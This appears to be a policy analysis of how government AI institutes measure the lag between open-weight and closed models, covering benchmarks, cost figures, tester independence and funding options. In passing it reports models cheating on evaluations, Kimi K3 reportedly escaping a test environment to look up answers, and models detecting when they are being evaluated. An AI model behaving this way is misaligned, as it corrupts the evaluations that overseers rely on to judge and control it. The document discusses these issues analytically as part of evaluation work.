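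Undetected cheating would make a model look more capable than it is. If a model cheated in 14% of its runs, every attempt worked, and reviewers missed a quarter of them, its score would be about 3.5 points too high. An error of that size could easily change which closed model an open one appears to match, but it couldn't explain the 44-point difference between Kimi K3 and the leading American models on ExploitBench.

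The five models are all closed. The measured lag is too long if undetected cheating raises closed models' scores more than open-weight models' scores, and too short if it does the opposite. Cheating isn't limited to closed models, since the open-weight Kimi K3 reportedly escaped from a test environment and looked up answers online. UK AISI could show whether the lag is too long or too short by publishing the same cheating rates for open-weight models.

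### The DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation

The most disputed government result is the eight-month lag that CAISI (2026) reported for DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May. CAISI tested the model in April on nine benchmarks in five areas.

| Area | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 32% | 46% | 32% |
| Programming | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 73% | 79% | 74% |
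| Programming | PortBench | 78% | 41% | 60% | 44% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 74% | 72% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 87% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | – | 63% | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 90% | 92% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 93% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 92% | 94% | 96% |
| All areas | CAISI's combined score | 1260 | 749 | 999 | 800 |

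DeepSeek V4 Pro was close to the best American model in mathematics but far behind in hacking and abstract reasoning. On the combined scale, where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a given task, it trailed GPT-5.5 by 460 points, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times higher. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, released eight months earlier.

DeepSeek's own report had placed the model level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. Both sets of scores can be accurate, because DeepSeek and CAISI used different tests. CAISI chose its tests before it had any results, so it couldn't pick the ones on which the model did badly. But the choice of tests still affects the measured lag. CAISI gave each of the five areas equal weight, and the lag would have been shorter if mathematics had counted for more and hacking for less.

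The hacking result is also less certain than the others because CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on only some of the tasks and estimated the full score from those.

Outsiders can't easily check the results on the two benchmarks that aren't public. One is the version of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used, which belongs to the independent ARC Prize Foundation. The other is PortBench, CAISI's own programming test. CAISI also built the hacking benchmark but has made it public, so anyone with enough computing power could check the model's result on it, which was one of its worst.

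A low score on a secret test doesn't show that contamination (training on the test) raised a model's score on a public one. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% on the public SWE-Bench Verified but only 44% on the secret PortBench. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini dropped about as far, from 73% to 41%, so PortBench may just be much harder for less capable models.

The choice of comparison model had an even greater effect on the cost results. CAISI excluded American models that were significantly less capable than DeepSeek V4 Pro on public benchmarks or significantly more expensive per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. CAISI then compared costs only on tasks that both models solved. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41% more.

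UK AISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro about 45 times cheaper per task than Opus 4.5, which had similar hacking skill. CAISI's figure is more useful for choosing a cheap general model, while UK AISI's is more useful for estimating the cost of an attack. Neither figure shows how much cheaper Chinese models are in general.

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* questioned CAISI's conclusion that the gap between American and Chinese models was widening. On the Intelligence Index, a score that the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks, the gap had stayed roughly constant. The Decoder also wrote that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda".

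The two measures could show different trends even with the same test results. Going from 50% to 60% on a benchmark multiplies the odds of success by 1.5, but going from 89% to 99% multiplies them by about 12. An index that averages percentages counts both as ten points. As scores get close to 100%, a steady gap in points can therefore be a growing gap in odds. The disagreement is a good reason not to rely on CAISI's trend alone, but it doesn't show that CAISI distorted its results.

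### Why estimates of the lag differ

Others have also estimated the lag. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026 on its general index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used Artificial Analysis's scores to estimate a lag of 3.4 months for GLM-5.2. The researcher Sebastian Raschka used an older Artificial Analysis index, which he kept fixed so that later changes wouldn't affect the results. He found that most major open-weight models since May 2024 had been two to six months behind, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026).

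| Tester | Models compared | Skills | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models | Five areas | 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with American models | General | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with American models | Hacking | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Two open-weight models with closed models | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models with closed models | General | 4 months on average |
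| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 with closed models | General | 3.4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Major open-weight models with closed models | General | 2 to 6 months |

Part of the difference comes from which models were tested. CAISI's estimate of the general lag fell from eight months to six when it tested GLM-5.2 instead of DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI also compares Chinese models with American ones, while the others compare open-weight models with closed ones. The two comparisons overlap heavily, but OpenAI's gpt-oss is an open-weight American model, and Alibaba's latest flagship is a closed Chinese one.

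The measured lag of open-weight models also depends on which skills are tested. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an average lag of four months across skills, but about seven months on a test of furniture assembly from photographs.

A lag in months also doesn't show how far an open-weight model is behind the best closed model. yaroslavvb measures the lag from the first closed model that reached the open-weight model's score. GLM-5.2 scored 51, which GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had already reached 60. Epoch AI's results show the same difference. It found an average gap of 8 points and compared this with the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those models about eight months apart, twice Epoch AI's average lag.

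The measured lag also depends on the date used. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days before Moonshot published the weights. The lag is 52 days if it is measured to the launch of Moonshot's hosted version instead. By 3 December, Fable 5.1 had been out for 93 days and K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model in Raschka's ranking. The time open-weight users have waited for something better grows each day until the next release.

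Percentage gaps are even less useful, because a defender can't work out from a small gap on one test how many months are left. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 8% below Claude Fable 5.2 on Raschka's fixed index but 28% below it on Artificial Analysis's current one, calculated from the scores in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that in October Bloomberg Intelligence used the LiveBench benchmark to put the gap between the leading American and Chinese models at only 3%.

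Press reports can also drop the details that make an estimate useful. Tom's Hardware describes Epoch AI's six-to-seven-month figure for GLM-5.3 as a gap in "intelligence", but the Epoch AI article that gave the figure was about hacking. Tom's Hardware also suggests that the lag could grow to nine months because of tighter export controls and better protection against copying, but this is a forecast and doesn't belong in a list of measured lags.

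The hacking estimates matter most to defenders, and they agree fairly well. UK AISI estimated four to seven months, CAISI about four for both GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and Epoch AI six to seven for GLM-5.3. CAISI's eight-month estimate doesn't contradict them, because it also covers mathematics, science and other skills.

### The independence of the testers

The American government has told CAISI to promote national dominance in AI as well as test foreign rivals, and CAISI's parent department also supports American business. Readers therefore have good reason to ask whether CAISI would publish a result that embarrassed an American company or helped a Chinese one.

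It is hard to predict which way any bias would run, because a long lag makes American models look superior while a short one supports calls for tighter restrictions on China. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes how people in Washington cite the American lead when they argue about whether companies can slow down. Several told her that the lead had to grow first, but none could say clearly how large it should be. If officials have no figure in mind, they can use almost any estimate to support the policy they already prefer.

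CAISI's results don't consistently support one political position, so the centre probably isn't only trying to make Chinese models look bad. Its July assessment found a shorter lag than its May evaluation did, and also found that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking well. CAISI's hacking estimate for GLM-5.2 matched the lower end of UK AISI's range.

Selective publication may be a more serious problem than false numbers, because accurate reports can still mislead if officials can decide which tests the public sees. Without a full CAISI report on gpt-oss, readers can't tell whether an American open-weight model shares the weaknesses CAISI criticises in Chinese ones. The reported order to stop publishing results on leading models would make this problem worse.

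UK AISI doesn't share CAISI's duty to promote American companies, but it relies on cooperation from closed developers. Its blog lists partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft and joint work with Anthropic and OpenAI, but nothing similar with a Chinese developer. CAISI also runs many of its tests with Inspect, which UK AISI created, so a fault in Inspect could affect both institutes' results and make their agreement look more convincing than it is.

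### Making the results easier to check

Publishing every task would let anyone repeat a test, but developers could then train on the tasks. A tester could instead publish some tasks immediately and the rest a year later. Meanwhile, an institute in another country could run the secret tasks on its own computers. The joint test of Kimi K3 was a step in this direction, but the two institutes published only one set of conclusions. Separate results from each, with the differences explained, would have revealed more about the errors.

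Repeating a test is much easier with open weights than with a closed model. A university can download the exact files that CAISI used, and the developer can't change them between tests. For others to repeat its tests, CAISI would have to publish the version of the weights, the instructions, the software settings and the token limit. It should also name every comparison model. These details might have explained why GLM-5.2 has two ExploitBench scores.

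Testers should also replace a single score with a curve showing how success rises with the number of tokens. UK AISI already tests leading models at several token limits and is trying to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones. For an open-weight model, a second curve could show results for the version with its refusals removed. The tester could then repeat both measurements after six months, using the best public tools and fine-tuned copies. This would show how quickly the first results had gone out of date, and would cost less than building a new test.

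### The missing evidence on biology

Better methods can't make up for a lack of published tests, and the largest gap is in biology. Public government results don't show how much an open-weight model would help someone make a dangerous pathogen. CAISI didn't check whether GLM-5.2's biology answers were correct, so a detailed answer could count as a worrying result even if it was wrong and would waste months of an attacker's time.

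CAISI's general science scores don't measure how much a model helps people with laboratory work. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, but laboratory work also requires people to follow a procedure, notice when it has failed and correct it.

A useful experiment would give one group of novices an open-weight model with its refusals removed and another group only the internet. A third group could use a closed model with its normal safeguards, to show what those safeguards achieve. All three would attempt the same harmless laboratory task that requires skills similar to those needed for the dangerous work.

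If 10% of people succeeded with the internet and 20% with the open-weight model, the experiment would need about 200 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of evidence. With 20 people per group, the expected result would be two successes against four, a difference that could easily arise by chance. A small study that found no effect would therefore be poor evidence that the model was safe.

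## Whether governments should keep paying for this testing

Running more trials, improving elicitation and properly studying biology would cost more than governments spend now. Few people have publicly opposed testing open-weight models in particular, but several complaints about government AI testing are harder to answer for these models because the tests come too late to stop their release.

### Testing before release instead

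Some critics want governments to focus on tests that come early enough to prevent harm. According to Westminster Brief, the British Labour MP Anneliese Dodds complained in Parliament that UK AISI's pre-release analysis of models "did not prevent Grok's production of over 3 million sexualised images". Grok is the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Dodds asked whether Britain should review its voluntary approach, now that even some unlikely people were calling for compulsory vetting.

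If testing before release achieved so little, testing afterwards looks like even worse value for money. Ministers also tend to defend UK AISI by pointing to problems it catches early. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AI minister Kanishka Narayan praised the institute's work with developers to fix vulnerabilities "before they are widely used". There is good evidence of this benefit. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) notes that the safety documents for OpenAI's and Anthropic's recent models list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found. Nobody has a comparable list of fixes that developers made to open-weight models.

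The Grok case, though, mainly shows that an early test is of little use if nobody has to act on it. UK AISI has no regulatory powers, so it could not have made xAI change anything. CAISI had the same problem when the Commerce Department blocked Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI seems to have run its own tests a few days earlier, but Transformer concludes that they had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle between senior officials and business leaders.

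Compulsory testing in Britain would also have limited reach. Parliament could ban British companies from hosting untested models, but Moonshot could still publish the weights from Beijing. The government seemed to accept this in February 2025, when a minister said UK AISI would test models "wherever they come from, open or closed" and share the research with allies (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

Where a developer cooperates, tests before release should take priority. But dropping the open-weight tests would save little money, because an institute that has already built a set of hacking tasks and run closed models on them can reuse those tasks for open-weight models. The institute also needs both sets of results to estimate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

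### Spending the money on defences

Software updates, incident response and DNA synthesis screening are useful regardless of what the next model can do. A hospital with an old, vulnerable server would benefit more from an engineer than from a report on GLM-5.3. Peter Haigh's advice to British organisations supports this objection, since almost all of it would also protect them from human attackers.

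But the testing budgets are too small to pay for much defence. The White House's budget request for 2027 would cut CISA, the American cyber-defence agency, by $707 million, and CISA already has nearly 1,000 fewer staff than in January 2025, according to MeriTalk. Giving CISA all of CAISI's $10 million would offset about 1.4% of the cut.

Critics have a better case within NIST, CAISI's parent agency. In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, NIST asks for $16 million more for CAISI and $4.5 million less for its own cybersecurity and privacy programme. Government Executive, in *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump’s FY27 budget* (2026), describes the whole request as a shift from cybersecurity and standards towards areas that include AI, though it expects Congress to change the plan a lot. Britain has funded both AI testing and cybersecurity. DSIT (2026), the annual report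 of the department that then housed UK AISI, also describes a £210 million plan to strengthen the government's cyber defences.

Governments also have to decide which defences to fund first. Suppose a health ministry can afford either to replace old hospital computers or to enforce DNA screening this year. If open-weight models can already break into the computers but are years away from helping a novice make a virus, the ministry should replace the computers first. If the biological danger is closer, it should probably start with screening, because a pandemic would do far more damage. Testing can inform this choice only if governments measure the lag in biology as well as in hacking.

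### Leaving it to private evaluators

Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked the Associated Press what role government testing has if the largest AI companies set up their own evaluation systems or hire outside firms. His question is even harder to answer for open-weight models, because private testers can download them without permission. Epoch AI's experiment with Firefox, for example, has already led to a fix in real software.

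Governments have a clearer advantage over private evaluators when comparing open-weight models with closed ones, which requires access to closed models with their safeguards off. Private evaluators can get this access too, but AI companies can limit it or stop using those evaluators, as the Associated Press points out. Companies can also refuse a government, since their agreements are voluntary, but they would probably find that more awkward.

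Governments also have classified knowledge that a private firm without security clearance can't offer. A good test of whether a model helps someone build a weapon should concentrate on the steps where real attempts have failed, and some of that information is secret. A British minister said in March 2026 that UK AISI works with the national security community, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Transformer reports that AISI's interim director was previously a chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. NIST expects CAISI to develop test methods with American defence and intelligence agencies, although the evaluations CAISI leads are unclassified. Outsiders can't judge how much this knowledge improves the tests.

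A regulator or court may also give more weight to an official result than to one from a company that sells security software. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) made a similar argument to Congress in April, in a letter signed by 26 organisations, including universities, campaign groups and the software company Workday. The signatories called NIST a "trusted and impartial leader" in technical standards and asked Congress to increase its AI funding. They didn't mention open-weight models, so the letter is better support for government testing in general than for testing these models in particular.

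These advantages don't apply to everything CAISI has tested. Private companies already measure coding skill, prices and political slant, often on newer models. CAISI could stop doing this work, except for using unpublished problems to check developers' claims, and spend the money on hijacking, biology and comparisons with closed models. It could also pay a private group to run more experiments like the Firefox one.

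### When results become trade policy

Some people fear that a government will use its tests to help its own companies sell more. NIST gave them good reason when it wrote in its budget request that the extra money for CAISI will promote America's "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed five areas of focus for CAISI, including tracking competition with China and encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, but none was about helping firms use foreign models safely.

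Three senior CAISI officials will report to White House officials, CNA reported in October. Critics told the Associated Press that the administration might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry, while others thought the change could bring CAISI more prominence and money. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, objected that treating model safety as a national security matter encourages secrecy. In Britain, a minister said in July that UK AISI would similarly become part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly.

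American political pressure can also work against American companies. In April the White House removed CAISI's director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in the job. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic.

Ending the tests wouldn't stop governments from restricting Chinese models for trade reasons. Agencies banned DeepSeek before CAISI had tested it, and they could ban another Chinese model on equally little evidence. Published results let a company or a foreign government challenge the technical part of the case for a ban, but only if CAISI also publishes results that are inconvenient for the U.S. government, as it did when it found GLM-5.2 fairly resistant to hijacking. If officials release only the results that help American sellers, they are spending public money to promote those sellers' products.

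Some members of Congress have discussed moving CAISI out of the Commerce Department, whose main job is to promote economic growth. According to Transformer, the options include the Energy, State and War departments. The Energy Department has national security expertise and large computers, which would help with testing. A move to the War Department would do little to reassure people who think CAISI's test results serve American power.

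### What the programmes cost

CAISI received $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year, as it did in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. It also has a $10 million government loan spread over two years, Transformer reports. British ministers set aside £240 million for UK AISI in the 2025 Spending Review, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The money is part of a £2 billion AI settlement that Highways Magazine says runs from 2026–27 to 2029–30, so UK AISI's funding should average about £60 million a year.

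| Programme | Funding per year |
|---|---|
| CAISI, 2026 appropriation | $10 million |
| CAISI, with half of the loan | about $15 million |
| CAISI, under a bill in the House of Representatives | $20 million |
| CAISI, under the White House request for 2027 | $27 million |
| CAISI, the bill's sponsor's estimate of what it needs | about $100 million |
| UK AISI, average for 2026–27 to 2029–30 | about £60 million |

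The 2027 request adds $16 million to a base that NIST puts at $11 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives the total as $28 million and doesn't explain the $1 million difference. The bill's sponsor, Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, proposed a $100 million amendment but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what CAISI would need.

These budgets cover all of each institute's work, and official figures for the share spent on open-weight models are hard to find. CAISI also tests American closed models without publishing the results, so it is hard to tell from its public reports where the money goes.

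Staff cost far more than computing. UK AISI's test, in which a model attacks a simulated company network, cost about $46 per run with GLM-5.2 at list prices. One of the senior evaluation scientists NIST wants to hire would earn $169,279 a year, enough for almost 3,700 such runs. Staff have to design the network, make sure it works, check the records for cheating and build a harder network when models start to beat it. They have to keep building harder networks because closed models keep improving.

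UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff and has tested over 30 advanced models, according to DSIT. CAISI's staff is less than a third the size of UK AISI's, Transformer reports. NIST wants to add 34 posts, including two for specialists in cyberattacks. None of the job titles is specific to biologists, although they could fill some of the research posts. Pay and benefits for the new staff would take about a third of the extra $16 million, and much of the rest would go on contracts, equipment and running costs. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that CAISI struggles to recruit because people with these skills can easily earn more in industry.

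With the funding increase, NIST plans to publish eight reports on leading models in 2027 instead of four. That would be about $4 million for each extra report, which is an overestimate because CAISI would also spend the money on unpublished tests and research. By 2029 NIST expects to publish twelve reports instead of five, so the same increase would come to about $2.3 million for each extra report.

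### What a result is worth

A test result has practical value only if someone does something different because of it. The basic calculation is:

net value = (chance that the result changes a decision × loss avoided) − cost of the test

Suppose a government spends $2 million a year testing open-weight models, and a result might persuade companies to fix a weakness, saving them $100 million after the cost of the fix. The programme would break even if it had a 2% chance each year of prompting that fix.

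A report prevents damage only if it causes companies to fix a weakness sooner than they otherwise would. Suppose there is a 10% chance that companies fix the weakness after reading the report, and that if they do, there is a 60% chance they would have fixed it at the same time anyway. The report then has only a 4% chance of changing what happens. If it also arrives after half of the damage has been done, it can prevent at most the remaining $50 million.

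| Situation | Chance of changing the decision | Loss still avoidable | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody would have acted without the report | 10% | $100 million | $8 million |
| 60% chance of acting anyway | 4% | $100 million | $2 million |
| 60% chance of acting anyway, late report | 4% | $50 million | $0 |
| 90% chance of acting anyway, late report | 1% | $50 million | −$1.5 million |

Whether a testing programme is an excellent investment or a waste of money can depend on two numbers that governments haven't publicly tried to measure. In Project Glasswing, for example, defenders acted without a measurement of the lag. Whether a report is late depends on who uses it. A report published a month after a model's release is late for a network defender, but may be early enough for a firm that chooses a model several months later.

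A report can also help by making people act sooner. If the weakness costs $10 million a month and the report brings the fix forward by three months, it avoids $30 million in losses. The programme then needs about a 7% chance of doing this to break even. This may be the most realistic case for network defenders, since most of them will install an update eventually.

The government should subtract the expected cost of mistakes from the value of testing. For example, a 5% chance that a misleading report causes firms to spend $20 million replacing a good model reduces that value by $1 million. Reassuring results can add value by preventing unnecessary spending. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 may have saved some organisations from an expensive emergency response, though there is no public estimate of the savings.

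This calculation is easy to misuse by choosing a huge loss. If a test might help avoid a $100 billion catastrophe, a $2 million programme breaks even with a 1 in 50,000 chance of success. Nobody can tell a chance of 1 in 50,000 from one of 1 in 5 million, and the second would make the programme a bad investment. The argument would also justify almost any other spending to prevent the same catastrophe, including the DNA screening that critics prefer. The case for a programme is much stronger if its supporters can name ordinary decisions it has a reasonable chance of changing, such as which model a health service uses to read patients' emails.

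Some test results can't change any decision. If an agency will ban every DeepSeek product because the company stores data in China, the agency gains nothing from a $2 million study of DeepSeek's hacking skill. A tester could avoid some of this waste by first asking the study's likely users what result would make them act differently.

### Watching what happens after release

To judge whether this testing is worth its cost, governments need to know how much harm open-weight models do in practice. Monitoring models in use is the obvious way to find out, but it is difficult even for closed models. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a CAISI report by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), describes the problems, drawing on 87 papers and three workshops with federal agencies and about 200 outside experts.

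The experts divide monitoring into six areas: whether a system still works as intended, whether the service is reliable, how well it serves its users, whether it is secure, whether it complies with rules and how it affects people more widely. Organisations share little information about incidents or the components of their systems. Records of what a system did may be scattered across many computers. Gradual changes in performance and deceptive behaviour are hard to detect, and few people have the skills to do the work. They also hadn't settled who should monitor or how often.

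Most of these problems are worse for open-weight models, because no single organisation has records of how people use them. Rao and colleagues also study only individual AI systems and leave out how models spread, which is one of the main things a government would want to know about open weights.

Testing partly makes up for this, because a tester can measure what a private copy could do without seeing what anyone does with it. But Rao and colleagues note that models don't always perform in real use as they did in tests, and that some can detect when someone is evaluating them. The UK government also says that UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* is not an assessment of real-world risks today.

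Monitoring is easiest where the people running the model want to help. CAISI could ask 50 firms that use GLM-5.2 as an email agent to record attempted hijackings for three months, then compare the success rate with the rate in its own tests. If the firms' rate were far lower, others would know that the tests overestimated the risk for their kind of system. For criminal misuse, a government could pay the firms that clean up after break-ins to report, in a standard form, any signs that the attackers used AI.

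Rao and colleagues report that practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance on this kind of field study and incident monitoring. CAISI may struggle to provide that guidance with its current staff. By the time the monitoring report came out in March 2026, four of its eight authors had left NIST.

### Ways to fund the work

Governments can buy this testing in several forms, and each suits different users.

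| Form | Who benefits most | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| A full report on each major release | Adopters and procurement officials | Up-to-date results on older models |
| Regular retests of the leading open-weight models | Network defenders and closed developers | Detail about each model |
| A standing team that acts when a model nears a set level | Defenders facing a new danger, and developers planning their next release | Routine results for adopters |
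| Shared international testing | Buyers who distrust a single government | Speed and some secrecy |

For someone choosing a particular model, a full report is best because it can cover hijacking, refusals and the developer's claims together. But new models arrive too quickly for every one to get a full report. Between July and early November 2026, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3.1 Pro all became available. Without extra money, NIST plans to publish four reports a year, which would barely cover those models and leave none for closed models. CAISI would do better to publish short reports quickly and expand those on models that many people adopt.

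Regular retesting costs little once the tests exist. Running 100 hacking tasks on one model costs about $5,000 in computing, so testing three models every three months would cost about $60,000 a year. This would give defenders a current estimate of the lag and closed developers a recent baseline. A firm would learn little about how a model behaves with the firm's emails unless CAISI added hijacking tests, which are harder to automate well because attackers keep changing their methods.

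A standing team would save its most expensive work for the models that matter most, and might begin a full investigation only when an open-weight model first builds a complete exploit on ExploitBench. Under that rule, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 would have needed only brief reports, and the team could have put most of its effort into GLM-5.3. But the government has to keep paying specialists in quiet months, or they will leave for industry. Kratsios has suggested bringing experts into government for limited tours of duty, which could help if enough experts were available when a dangerous model appeared.

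This form can't work alone, because somebody has to test every strong model to find out whether it has reached the level. It fits well with cheap, regular retesting. The trigger also has to match the danger. A trigger based on hacking ability would miss a model that is poor at writing exploits but unusually helpful in biology, or one that is easy to hijack. Government buyers could pay for hijacking tests separately, since they benefit directly, and CAISI's agreement with the General Services Administration gives them a way to do so.

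Sharing the work between countries would reduce duplication and make the results harder to dismiss as American trade policy. For example, a Korean institute could test the models Korean companies build on Qwen, while UK AISI ran the hacking tests and CAISI supplied the comparison with American models. An international network of government testers has already published key practices and open questions for measuring AI, according to NIST. The institutes would still need time to agree on methods, and would be reluctant to share biological tests based on secret information. Joint work would therefore suit the retests and procurement reports better than emergency testing.

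Of these forms, regular retesting by a small standing team looks like the best use of a limited budget. It is cheap to run, gives defenders an up-to-date estimate of the lag, which they need, and reserves the expensive work for models whose results might change a decision. Adopters would lose some detailed reports, but private testers can replace some of them.

The government would also need a better measure of success. NIST plans to judge the extra money by the number of reports CAISI publishes, so eight reports that nobody used would count for more than two that led to action. CAISI could record which decision each report was meant to inform, when the result was ready and what the user then did. Congress could make new funding depend on those records and on publication, since a firm choosing an email agent can't use a result that stays inside the government.
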